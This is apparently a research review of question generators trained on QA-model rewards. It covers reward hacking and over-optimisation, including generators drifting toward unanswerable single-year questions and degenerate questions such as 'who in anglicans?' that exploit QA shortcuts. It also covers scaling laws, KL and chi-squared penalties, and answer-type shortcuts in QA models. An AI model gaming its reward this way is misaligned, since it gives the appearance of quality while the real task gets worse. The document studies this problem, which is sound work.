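Xie and colleagues do not report what share of the human questions ask "what year". If it is also 11.2%, the generator needs a gap of about 1.37β to reach 45.0% and about 89β to reach 99%, compared with 6.7β for 99% under the KL penalty. Copying human questions therefore does little to prevent a moderate shift but a lot to prevent a near-total one, because the copying loss grows without limit as the human questions become improbable. This would fit a share that rose to 45% but not to nearly 100%. However, Xie and colleagues also used early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving, so the generator may not have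 reached its optimum. Both formulas are also idealisations, because a real network can't set the probability of every question independently.

### Why a good score can fail under training

A score can agree well with quality on a generator's ordinary questions and still fail when used as its reward. Training favours the highest-scoring questions, and these may be of a kind that was too rare at first to affect the measured agreement.

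Suppose 60% of a starting generator's questions are clear and answerable, with a reward of 1.2. Another 39.5% are muddled and unanswerable, with a reward of 0.2. The last 0.5% are unanswerable year questions about passages that mention only one year, with a reward of 3.0. The correlation between reward and answerability is 0.92, so the reward looks excellent. The table shows how the optimum changes as the KL penalty gets weaker.

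| Penalty β | Clear questions | Muddled questions | Unanswerable year questions | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 1.08 |
| 1/2 | 72% | 6% | 22% | 1.53 |
| 1/3 | 35% | 1% | 64% | 2.34 |

At first, training mostly replaces muddled questions with clear ones, and quality improves. Once few muddled questions are left, the unanswerable year questions start to replace the clear ones. The average reward rises throughout, so this shift can't be detected from the average reward alone.

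This reward would probably pass the check against human judgement that Xie and colleagues recommend, because a sample of 200 questions would contain only one unanswerable year question on average. The check detects rewards that are poor from the start, as the confidence reward may have been.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the training reward correlates with the true goal on the starting model's behaviour, but optimising that reward makes the model do worse on the true goal than before. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars learn to keep traffic moving. Average speed is a sensible measure as long as everyone drives normally. When the cars are trained to maximise it, they block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait.

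They found the same pattern in language models, using a large reward model as the true goal and a smaller one as the training reward. Training with no penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which is much larger for outputs that used to be rare. In the last row of the table, the unanswerable year questions are 128 times as likely as before. The KL penalty for each of them is the logarithm of this ratio, about 4.9, while the chi-squared penalty is about 127. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better in the language-model test, with a true score of 16.94.

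### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training on a proxy score past the point where quality still rises with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labelled pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and language models then trained on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in this score followed

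$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. According to this formula, the score peaks at some distance from the start, and by about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores held up for longer.

Gao and colleagues considered whether random errors in the reward could explain the fall, but under simple assumptions such errors only make the true gain smaller than the reward suggests and never reverse it. They think the main cause is that the outputs become unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for example, the reward model will keep favouring length after extra length stops helping. A question about the year a book was born is a similar case, since annotators are unlikely to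 have written anything like it.

In their tests, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the true score at a given distance from that point, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. This is compatible with the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues found, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared against a model that had trained without any penalty and had already collapsed.

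Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, in a simplified model, that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

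$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from, and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Beyond a K of about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, against 57.1% for M itself, though ln M without the root did almost as well (99.0%). By the formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit on improvement by only about 40%.

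A QA model doesn't learn from comparisons, so the law does not apply to it directly. But the upper limit in the proof is zero when M is zero, and HotpotQA contains no pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. Adding more questions of the same kind would not change that, but training on unanswerable ones would.

The modern rewards most similar to the confidence reward are those that train language models using majority votes or the model's own confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model to agree with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model of such training. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

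How the output degrades depends on the reward. According to *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), confidence-based rewards push models towards common, formulaic text. In the experiments in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewards based on the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, while rewards for low uncertainty at each step made them repetitive.

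## Why date questions: tests of QA models and their training data

Xie and colleagues suggest that year questions increased because the training data, HotpotQA, contains so many questions about dates that the QA model learned to favour them. Another explanation is that dates are easy for the QA model, because a short text rarely contains more than a few to choose between. A QA model should be most accurate on the answer types most common in its training data if frequency matters most, but on types with few candidates, even uncommon ones, if ease matters most.

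Several groups have measured QA models' accuracy by answer type. Accuracy was highest on dates each time, although dates were never the most common type. This suggests that QA rewards favour date questions because they are easier to answer, but it doesn't explain what makes them easier.

### How common dates are in HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 HotpotQA questions and sorted the answers by type. People made up 30%, groups and organisations 13%, locations 10%, dates 9%, and numbers and works of art 8% each. Because the sample is small, the true share could be about 5% to 16% for dates and 22% to 40% for people, but people are still clearly more common. If the QA model just favoured the most common answer type in its training data, the generator should have learned to ask "who" questions.

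Xie and colleagues may have been counting something else, since they wrote about questions that ask about a date or time. A question can depend on dates but have a name as its answer, such as which of two people was born first. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, searched HotpotQA for these comparisons using phrases like "born first" and "lived longer". They found 997 in the training and development sets, about 1% of the questions. The full share must be higher, because the search covered only births and deaths and missed questions such as which of two magazines appeared first. But these questions can hardly have taught the QA model to pick a year, because the right answer is a name.

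Yang and colleagues chart the wordings of HotpotQA questions but give no percentages. The starting generator provides an indirect estimate of the share worded "what year", because it learned only by copying human questions, and 11.2% of its own questions used that wording. That is close to the 9% of answers that are dates, though a generator may overuse common phrases.

The frequency explanation could still hold because of how questions are worded. A question about a person can ask "who", "which actor" or "what singer", while most questions about years use "what year" or "when". "What year" could therefore be one of the most common phrases in HotpotQA even though dates are a minor answer type, and the QA model could have learned something specific to that phrase.

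### Accuracy by answer type

When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD, they tested a simple QA model on it, a logistic regression that scored phrases from the passage using features such as shared words and grammatical structure. The table compares the model's F1 with human F1 for each answer type.

| Answer type | Share of answers | Model F1 | Human F1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
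| Date | 8.9% | 72.1 | 93.9 | 21.8 |
| Other number | 10.9% | 62.5 | 92.9 | 30.4 |
| Person | 12.9% | 56.2 | 95.4 | 39.2 |
| Location | 4.4% | 55.4 | 94.1 | 38.7 |
| Other named entity | 15.3% | 52.2 | 92.6 | 40.4 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | 46.5 | 88.3 | 41.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | 37.9 | 86.8 | 48.9 |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | 31.2 | 82.4 | 51.2 |
| Clause | 3.7% | 34.3 | 84.5 | 50.2 |
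| Other | 2.7% | 34.8 | 86.1 | 51.3 |

The model scored 16 points higher on dates than on persons, and 26 points higher than on common noun phrases, which are over three times as frequent as dates. People did slightly worse on dates than on persons, so something about date questions helped the model in particular. We would expect this if the model could often find the right date without fully understanding the question.

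Frequency may still have played a part. Across the ten types, the rank correlation between share and model score is about 0.5, mainly because rare types such as clauses and adjective phrases have low scores. But answers of these types are also hard to pick out of a passage, so SQuAD alone can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

A Japanese dataset with a different mix of questions gives a similar result. *JaQuAD* (So, Byun and colleagues, 2022) contains 39,696 questions, of which 49.4% ask for an object, 19.5% for a date or time, 15.5% for a person and 14.1% for a location. A Japanese version of BERT reached an F1 of 78.92 overall. It scored highest on dates and times, well above its average, followed by persons, objects and locations. This order doesn't match how frequent the question types are, since objects were the most common but came third.

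So and colleagues suggest that the model does better on question types with few plausible answers. It did badly on questions about manner and cause, which make up 0.5% and 1.0% of the dataset, and they attribute this to a lack of training data. Frequency probably matters when a type is that rare, but it is less likely to matter among the main types in HotpotQA, where even 9% of the training questions would be about 8,000.

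Two neural models tested on SQuAD also did best on "when" questions, which are not common there, making up 6.6% of a sample of 192 questions cited by So and colleagues. *A Fully Attention-Based Information Retriever* (Correia, Silva and colleagues, 2018) compared a new model, FABIR, with an older one, BiDAF. BiDAF processes a text in order with a recurrent network, while FABIR relies on attention, which relates all the words to one another directly. Their overall F1 scores were almost equal, at 77.6 for FABIR and 77.0 for BiDAF. Both also did well on "how many" and "how long" questions, and considerably worse on "how" and "why". Correia and colleagues explain that words for times stand out from the rest of a text, and that questions about times have a "smaller universe of possible answers".

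Ho and colleagues wrote simple questions about when people were born or died. HGN, a model trained on HotpotQA, reached an F1 of 94.64 on them, against 81.13 on HotpotQA's own questions. The comparison is unfair because the simple questions don't require combining facts. But each passage covered two people, so the model had at least two dates to choose from. It nearly always chose the right one, so it must have used more than the answer type.

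However, a model can find dates without being able to compare them. Ho and colleagues also asked HGN yes-or-no questions about whether one date comes before another. HGN got 53.08% right, close to chance, and reached 100% only after training on such questions.

These scores all measure accuracy on answerable questions. Confidence should roughly follow accuracy on such questions, so the QA models were probably more confident about dates too. The scores don't show how the models handle unanswerable questions.

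### Few candidates or clear boundaries?

None of these groups counted the candidates in their passages. They saw high scores on date questions and explained them afterwards, and their explanations do not quite agree. Rajpurkar and colleagues write that persons and other named entities have many more candidates than dates do, while So and colleagues include persons among the types with few plausible candidates.

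FABIR and BiDAF both did worst on short passages, which seems to count against the idea, since short passages should contain fewer candidate answers. Correia and colleagues suggest this may be because a short passage has fewer simple facts to ask about, so the annotators had to write more elaborate questions.

Dates may also be easy because they are short. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention this alongside the number of candidates, since most dates and numbers in their data are single tokens. Their model chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of the difficulty was in finding the exact span within it. Several spans may seem right for a name, such as "Marie Curie" and "The physicist Marie Curie", while the year 1891 has no such variants. Correia and colleagues found that both neural models, FABIR and BiDAF, scored above 75 on answers of fewer than four words, but 60.4 and 67.3 respectively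 on answers of more than ten.

Clear boundaries would increase the confidence reward even if every answer type had the same number of candidates. Suppose a QA model gives "Curie" a probability of 1 as the end of the answer but splits the start probability evenly between "The" and "Marie". Both spans name the same person, but the confidence is √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71, and the reward is 1.23. For a year with a confidence of 0.95, the reward is 3.00. Clear boundaries might also explain why the generator came to produce "what year" questions rather than "when" questions, because the answer to a "when" question could be a year, a full date or a phrase such as "after the war".

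Few candidate answers and clear answer boundaries both make date questions easier, regardless of how many date questions the training data contain. They would need different fixes, so adding a second year to every passage would remove the advantage of having one candidate but not the advantage of having a one-word answer.

### How much of HotpotQA yields to matching the answer type

Type matching works only if the passage contains a single candidate. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that HotpotQA passages meet this condition surprisingly often. In the dataset's standard setting, the QA model receives ten paragraphs with each question. Two contain the facts the annotator used, and the other eight are distractors that a search program picks because their wording resembles the question.

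Min and colleagues built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine facts from two of them. It still reached an F1 of 67.08, not far below the 69.76 of the best system they compared it with. On a sample of 200 questions, people scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when one of the two essential paragraphs was missing.

To find out why, the researchers examined 100 bridge questions, in which the reader is supposed to identify a linking person or thing before looking for the answer. One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader should first find out that the reserve protects bonobos, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it. They sorted the questions as follows:

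| What the question requires | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Facts from both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question is simple | 8% |
| Unclear (wrong or ambiguous answer in the dataset) | 4% |

The bonobo question has weak distractors, and a model can answer most such questions by matching the type of thing the question asks for. Much of the wording is then unnecessary. When Min and colleagues cut each question down to five tokens, starting at the question word, the model's F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13. Cutting "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" in the same way would leave only "what year?"

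They also made the distractors harder by choosing, from the 50 paragraphs most similar to each question, the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell to 46.84. It fell to 40.73 when they also required the distractors to be about the same type of thing as the essential paragraphs. Matching the types accounts for about 6 of the 26 points lost, and the rest came from using the model's ratings to choose distractors. After the model was trained on the harder distractors, its F1 rose to between 58 and 60 on both new test sets.

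Min and colleagues do not break their results down by answer type, and the types in their examples, such as animals and government positions, are much narrower than "year". Ten Wikipedia paragraphs usually mention many years, so matching the answer type would rarely be enough to answer a year question in this setting. The passages in the experiment by Xie and colleagues were much shorter, so they were far more likely to mention only one year.

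Yang and colleagues found that shorter inputs make HotpotQA easier in general. Their QA model had an F1 of 58.28 when given ten paragraphs, 63.58 when given only the two essential ones, and 66.98 when given only the sentences that support the answer.

### Which shortcuts QA models learn first

If type matching were the easiest shortcut for a QA model to learn, that would help explain why it affected the reward. Shinoda and colleagues compared it with two other shortcuts, answer position and word matching. A model using answer position looks for the answer in the first sentence. A model using word matching looks in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.

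They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but different pretraining, on questions that all three shortcuts could solve. They then tested the models on questions that only one shortcut, or none, could solve. The models scored highest where answer position worked, and this advantage appeared within the first few hundred training steps. They also scored higher where either of the other shortcuts worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of all three.

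To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, the researchers used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the correct answers to someone who has only the questions and passages. An answer costs one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2 and three bits if the probability is 1/8. Shinoda and colleagues trained a model on a tiny part of the data, added up the cost of the answers in the next part, trained a new model on everything up to that point, and continued until they had used all the data:

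$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{S}\;\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,D_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{k-1}(y \mid x)}$$

Here S is the number of parts, and Dₖ is part k of the data. Each example has a question with its passage, x, and a correct answer, y. The probability pₖ₋₁ comes from the model trained on all earlier parts. For the first part, every possible answer gets the same probability. The faster a model learns to give correct answers high probabilities, the lower the total. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits for training sets in which only one shortcut works. The totals for Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, are not comparable with those for SQuAD because the training sets differ in size.

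| Dataset and model | Answer position | Word matching | Type matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| Natural Questions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

Type matching seems the most likely of the three shortcuts to explain the preference for date questions, although it is the hardest to learn on SQuAD and about as hard as word matching on Natural Questions. It is the only one that directly favours some answer types over others. Answer position can't explain a preference for one kind of question because it does not depend on the question. A QA model that used position alone would be equally confident about every question on a passage, so asking about years would not increase the generator's reward. Word matching would reward questions that copy the passage, whatever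 they ask for.

Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of training questions that a shortcut could not solve. For answer position, once this share reached 70%, BERT did equally well on questions the shortcut could solve and questions it could not. For type matching, BERT did better on questions with a single candidate at almost every share. They conclude that rebalancing the training data is not enough to remove this shortcut. The gap may also arise because passages with one candidate are easier, even for a model that uses the whole question.

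Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested how skewed the training data must be before a model depends on answer position. They trained BERT only on SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence. It then scored 85.81 F1 on development questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.12 on all others. Its F1 on the full development set was 37.48, compared with 85.06 for BERT trained on a random sample of the same size. In the full training set, about 32% of answers are in the first sentence. BERT trained on that set scored 88.68 on answers in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest, so it showed almost no position bias.

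The skew also matters for type matching. Lai and colleagues trained ten versions of a QA model, raising the share of questions that a shortcut could solve from 0% to 90%. At 90%, the F1 on questions that needed real comprehension dropped to 55. In one of their examples, the question is when a man graduated, and the passage contains two times that would fit "when". BiDAF, trained without shortcut questions, connected "graduate" with "received his master's degree" and chose the right year, 1506. When more than 70% of its training questions were shortcut questions, it only matched "when" to a time and answered incorrectly.

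These experiments suggest that the frequency explanation should be based on the share of date questions in the training data that can be answered by picking the only date available, rather than on the total number of date questions. A dataset with few date questions could still teach the habit if nearly all of them had only one candidate date. No one has reported this share for HotpotQA.

The QA model may give high scores to unanswerable date questions even if it has not learned a shortcut. If it was trained only on answerable questions, its training justifies high confidence in a passage's only year, as the previous section argued, even if it can choose correctly when there are two. HGN's good results on passages with several dates therefore do not show that it would give a low score to an unanswerable question about a passage with one.

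### Evidence from current language models

Newer language models often answer from memory, without a passage, and most recent tests of their confidence have them do this. For the most relevant test, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. They compared 15 ways of measuring confidence. A common one is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree.

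With LLaMA-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while confidence measured by agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The model was right more often, but it gave different correct answers, which the measure counted as doubt. Confidence fell less in the 8-billion-parameter version, by 5.6 percentage points rather than 15.4. Wang and colleagues think confidence falls further in larger models because they have learned more of the correct answers. Using a more capable model could therefore make this problem worse.

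The drop depends on how one measures confidence. When the researchers showed the same model several candidate answers and asked whether the one it had given was true, its confidence hardly changed (88.1% with one correct answer and 87.9% with six).

Xie and colleagues encountered the same weakness with the question about the publisher AARP, whose name appears in the passage in several forms. Using agreement as a reward for writing questions would probably favour those with only one possible answer, such as "What year was she born?" But Wang and colleagues did not train a generator, and they varied the number of correct answers, not the number of wrong candidates or the answer type. The models they tested date from 2024 and are well behind the best current ones.

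Date questions may not be easy without a passage. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revises SimpleQA, a test of how well language models recall obscure facts. Dates were the answer to 32.8% of the original questions and persons to 24.1%. The researchers evened out the answer types because the mix can skew the results, for instance by penalising models that are weak at processing dates. Someone trying to recall when a small town was founded has hundreds of possible years to choose from. A text that mentions only one year removes that difficulty, so date questions are probably easy because of the text rather than because they ask about dates.

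People wrote the questions in SimpleQA, and many of these also ask about dates. Of the 4,326 questions, 119 ask when a municipality in Colombia was founded. Haas and colleagues suspect that the question writers' incentives caused this. The parallel with the generator is loose, but in both cases asking about a date may have been an easy way to get a question accepted.

### The missing test

The evidence suggests that QA-model rewards favour date questions mainly because they are easy to answer, rather than because they are common in the training data. Dates are a small share of the answers in HotpotQA and SQuAD, yet QA models do better on them than on far more common answer types. Frequency seems to matter mainly for very rare types and, indirectly, through the share of training questions that a shortcut can solve. It is less clear whether years are easy because the passage contains few other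 plausible answers or because a year is a single word. Nearly all the evidence measures accuracy on answerable questions, not the reward itself.

A direct test would compare the confidence reward across question types, using matched answerable and unanswerable questions. For the sentence about Marie Curie's move to Paris in 1891, one pair could ask what year she moved there, which the sentence answers, and what year she discovered radium, which it doesn't. Matching pairs would ask for a person instead of a year. Each passage would have two versions, one with a single candidate answer and one with several.

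One could then add a sentence saying that Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911. If the QA model favours the phrase "what year" because it was common in training, the radium question should keep its high reward. If the reward was high because 1891 was the only year in the passage, it should fall sharply, and unanswerable questions about a person should get a high reward whenever the passage names only one person. One could check the effect of boundaries by comparing years with one-word names.

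This test would require only the QA model and a few hundred edited passages, with no generator to train. One could also retrain the QA model on HotpotQA with most of the date questions removed. If year questions still received higher rewards than others, the frequency of date questions in the training data could not be the main cause.

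## Other training experiments and why their results differ

Between 2017 and 2021, four other groups trained question generators on QA-based rewards, and none reported a rise in year questions. Two groups' generators produced questions that a QA model answered well but that read badly. The other two groups reported modest improvements. In all four experiments, the generator received a target answer along with the passage, unlike in Xie and colleagues' experiment, which is probably the main reason the results differed. A generator given "Marie Curie" as the target answer has little opportunity to ask for a year, although it can still raise its reward in other ways.

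### Tricks that work with a fixed answer

Yuan and colleagues trained their generator on SQuAD. Their reward was the F1 score between the target answer and the answer from a QA model called MPCM. They expected that this reward could produce questions that were too simple or that exploited quirks of MPCM. The most obvious shortcut would be to put the answer in the question, so they stopped the generator from copying answer words from the passage. They also tried a fluency reward that favoured questions with lower perplexity.

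| Training | BLEU | QA score (F1) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human questions only | 10.2 | 65.3 | 175.7 |
| Fluency reward | 9.2 | 61.1 | 155.6 |
| QA reward | 10.5 | 74.2 | 300.9 |
| Both rewards | 9.2 | 70.2 | 183.1 |
| For comparison: questions written by people | – | 70.5 | 87.7 |

The QA reward raised MPCM's score on generated questions from 65.3 to 74.2, above its score on questions written by people. The score alone doesn't show whether the generator was exploiting MPCM or just writing easier questions. But perplexity rose from 175.7 to 300.9, so the wording had become less like that of human questions.

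One change visible in the printed samples is that the generator often put the question word at the end, as in "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" MPCM answered this question perfectly, although the question's perplexity was 775. For the same passage and target, the generator trained on the fluency reward asked about the name of a library. That question had a perplexity of 73, but MPCM's answer shared no words with the target. Yuan and colleagues explain that putting the question word at the end gives the question nearly the same form as the sentence in the passage, which makes the answer easier to match. This is close to the word matching that Shinoda and colleagues studied.

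Such questions can still be good. "Southern california is famous for what?" would suit a pub quiz. Yuan and colleagues announced a large human evaluation but reported no ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether people found the questions worse.

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel used the same generator design with a different QA model, QANet, and got a more extreme result. One of their passages traces Methodist beliefs to the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)", and the target answer is the two Wesleys. The human-written question was about who two of the founders were, whereas the generator trained on the QA reward alone produced "who in anglicans?"

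The word "anglicans" comes straight after the target answer in the passage, so the question "who in anglicans?" does little more than point to where the answer is. Zhang and Bansal warn that a generator can earn a high reward by copying words in or near the answer, but that it then loses its ability to write questions. Blocking the answer words, as Yuan and colleagues did, would not have prevented this question, because "anglicans" is not part of the answer.

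In Hosking and Riedel's experiments, training with the QA reward alone raised the QA score by 3.9 points, but BLEU fell by 4.5 and perplexity rose by 226. When they added a fluency reward, the QA score still rose by 2.0 and perplexity fell by 16.3. This second generator was therefore better than the one they started from on both scores used in training.

### What people thought of these questions

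People disagreed. Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer:

| Rewards used in training | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| QA and fluency | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| QA, fluency and adversarial discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| For comparison: questions written by people | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The discriminator in the third row is a classifier trained to distinguish generated questions from human-written ones. "Adversarial" means that its training continued while the generator trained. The discriminator did not improve fluency, and relevance stayed well below its starting level.

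For the Wesley passage, the generator trained with the QA and fluency rewards produced "who are the writings of the church 's founders?" This reads more like English than "who in anglicans?", but makes no more sense. The fluency reward improved perplexity but did not make the questions more fluent to human readers.

Hosking and Riedel did not have people rate the generator trained on the QA reward alone, so the ratings don't measure how much harm that reward does by itself. Some of the harm may have come from the fluency reward. Given the Wesley passage, a generator trained only on fluency repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" over and over.

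Across all the rated questions, the QA score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.439, and the language model's score correlated with fluency ratings at 0.355. Hosking and Riedel found that both scores identified the worst questions well but did not clearly separate mediocre questions from good ones. A good question will probably get a high QA score, but some poor questions do too, and training steers the model towards them.

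Zhang and Bansal had more success with the same kind of reward. They used the probability that the QA model gave to the target answer, and training on it raised that probability from 45.2% to 48.8% on average. This gain is about as large as Hosking and Riedel's, though the two QA measures are different. Zhang and Bansal's questions also became more like human ones, with BLEU-4 rising from 17.00 to 18.12, whereas Hosking and Riedel's became less like them.

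Human ratings give only weak evidence of this success. Zhang and Bansal also used a second reward, the probability that the generated question was a paraphrase of the human-written one. People rated only the generator trained with both rewards, so we can't tell from their ratings which reward was responsible for any improvement. In 300 comparisons with the starting generator, raters preferred the new question 160 times and the old one 131 times, with 9 ties. If the votes were independent and raters had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

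Testing the generated questions as training data provides better evidence for the answer-probability reward. Zhang and Bansal had each generator write questions for new Wikipedia passages, trained a QA model on those questions alone, and tested it on human-written questions from SQuAD. With their stronger generator, which used BERT, the QA model gave exactly the right answer to 58.63% of the human-written questions before the generator was trained with the reward and 60.12% after. Questions like "who in anglicans?" would probably have been poor training data, so it is unlikely that the generator was writing mostly such questions. But the gain is small, and the paraphrase reward alone led to a slightly higher score of 60.49%.

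The difference may come from a precaution. Zhang and Bansal combined the reward with continued training on human questions:

$$L = \gamma\,L_{\text{reward}} + (1 - \gamma)\,L_{\text{human}}$$

Training used a lower γ for the answer-probability reward (0.97) than for the paraphrase reward (0.99) to discourage copying from around the answer. The lower γ triples the weight on human questions, from 0.01 to 0.03.

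Other differences could matter as much. Zhang and Bansal started with a stronger generator, used a reward that changes more smoothly than F1, and sampled questions at random during training. Yuan and colleagues could not raise their rewards with random sampling, so they used beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable word sequences at each step. Hosking and Riedel also used beam search. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time.

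### Nine rewards under the same conditions

Zhu and Hauff noticed that earlier experiments differed in too many ways to compare their rewards, so they trained the same answer-aware generator on SQuAD with each of nine rewards. Their answer-match reward was the target's start probability multiplied by its end probability. Their confidence reward was the geometric mean that Xie and colleagues used, but without the logarithm.

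Three computer science students rated questions about 100 passages without knowing which generator had written them:

| Reward used in training | Syntax (1–3) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting generator) | 2.49 | 2.32 | 0.67 |
| Answer match | 2.50 | 2.39 | 0.72 |
| Confidence | 2.41 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Relevance to the passage | 2.39 | 2.19 | 0.61 |
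| Relevance to passage and answer | 2.30 | 2.22 | 0.63 |
| Relevance to passage, answer and human question | 2.40 | 2.22 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 2.47 | 2.18 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrase of the human question | 2.36 | 2.31 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning to the human question) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 0.69 |
| METEOR (word overlap with the human question) | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.67 |
| For comparison: questions written by people | 2.86 | 2.84 | 0.93 |

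The answer-match reward did best on relevance and answerability. The confidence reward hardly changed answerability, and the reward for relevance to the passage lowered it to 0.61. Xie and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with a small gain from the relevance reward and a large loss from the confidence reward.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. With 100 passages, the standard error of the difference between two generators is about 0.07, using the same rough calculation as for the ratings by Xie and colleagues earlier. The gain of 0.05 from the answer-match reward and the loss of 0.06 from the relevance reward are both smaller than that. The true standard error may be lower because the students judged every generator on the same passages, but Zhu and Hauff report no significance tests.

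The two experiments' results therefore do not clearly differ for the relevance reward, but they do seem to differ for the confidence reward. The confidence reward lowered answerability by 0.21 in one experiment and by 0.01 in the other, a difference of more than twice its standard error.

Part of the gap may come from differences in what the raters were asked to judge. The students saw the target answer and judged whether one could answer the question using the passage and that answer. Strictly applied, this rule makes a clear question about something else in the passage unanswerable, which would favour the answer-match reward because it also depends on the target. The workers in the experiment by Xie and colleagues had no target to consider. This difference can't explain why the confidence reward did so much better on SQuAD, though, because the stricter rule should have lowered its rating.

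Zhu and Hauff write that training on a reward always raised that reward's own score, but in their table the answer-match score fell from 65.60 to 65.48 when it was the reward. It stays between 65.34 and 65.60 for every generator, whatever the reward. They report a correlation of only 0.01 between the answer-match and confidence scores, and conclude that confidence may be a poor sign of whether a QA model can answer a question.

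That correlation is hard to believe. When the QA model's most probable span is the target, the answer-match score is the square of the confidence score. The QA model gave exactly the right answer to 80% of human questions, so the two scores should usually rise and fall together. A mistake in calculating or recording the answer-match scores seems more likely than true independence. If the mistake affected only the evaluation, the human ratings still reflect the reward's effect, but if it also affected training, it is unclear what the generator learned from. The training did have some effect, since BLEU-4 rose from 18.44 to 20.13, more than under any other reward.

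The scores also agreed poorly with the human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.11, between the confidence score and answerability, yet training on confidence brought no improvement. The answer-match score gave the best result, although its correlation with answerability was only 0.03. These two results don't fit the rule proposed by Xie and colleagues, that a reward helps if it agrees with human judgement. The relevance reward does fit it, with a correlation of −0.12 and the lowest answerability. The experiment is a weak test of the rule, given the doubts about the answer-match scores and the small differences in the ratings.

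If the relevance reward really was less useful on SQuAD, this may be because it had fewer errors to correct. Xie and colleagues found that the reward reduced a common error on HotpotQA, the use of names that do not occur in the passage. A generator given a target answer and a single paragraph probably makes this error less often. The starting generator in the SQuAD experiment already had an average relevance score of 85 out of 100.

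Zhu (2024), in *Towards Robust Automatic Question Generation For Learning*, reprints these results and notes as limitations that the experiment used only one dataset and covered only questions whose answer is a span of the passage.

### The five experiments side by side

The table includes the experiment by Xie and colleagues and has two rows for Zhu and Hauff, who tested both families of QA-based reward.

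| Experiment | Generator told the answer? | QA-based reward | Dataset | What people said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Answer match (F1) | SQuAD | No ratings reported |
| Hosking and Riedel | Yes | Answer match (F1) | SQuAD | Worse: fluency 3.34 to 3.05, relevance 3.12 to 2.75 (with a fluency reward added) |
| Zhang and Bansal | Yes | Answer match (probability) | SQuAD | Slightly better: 160 votes to 131 (with a paraphrase reward added) |
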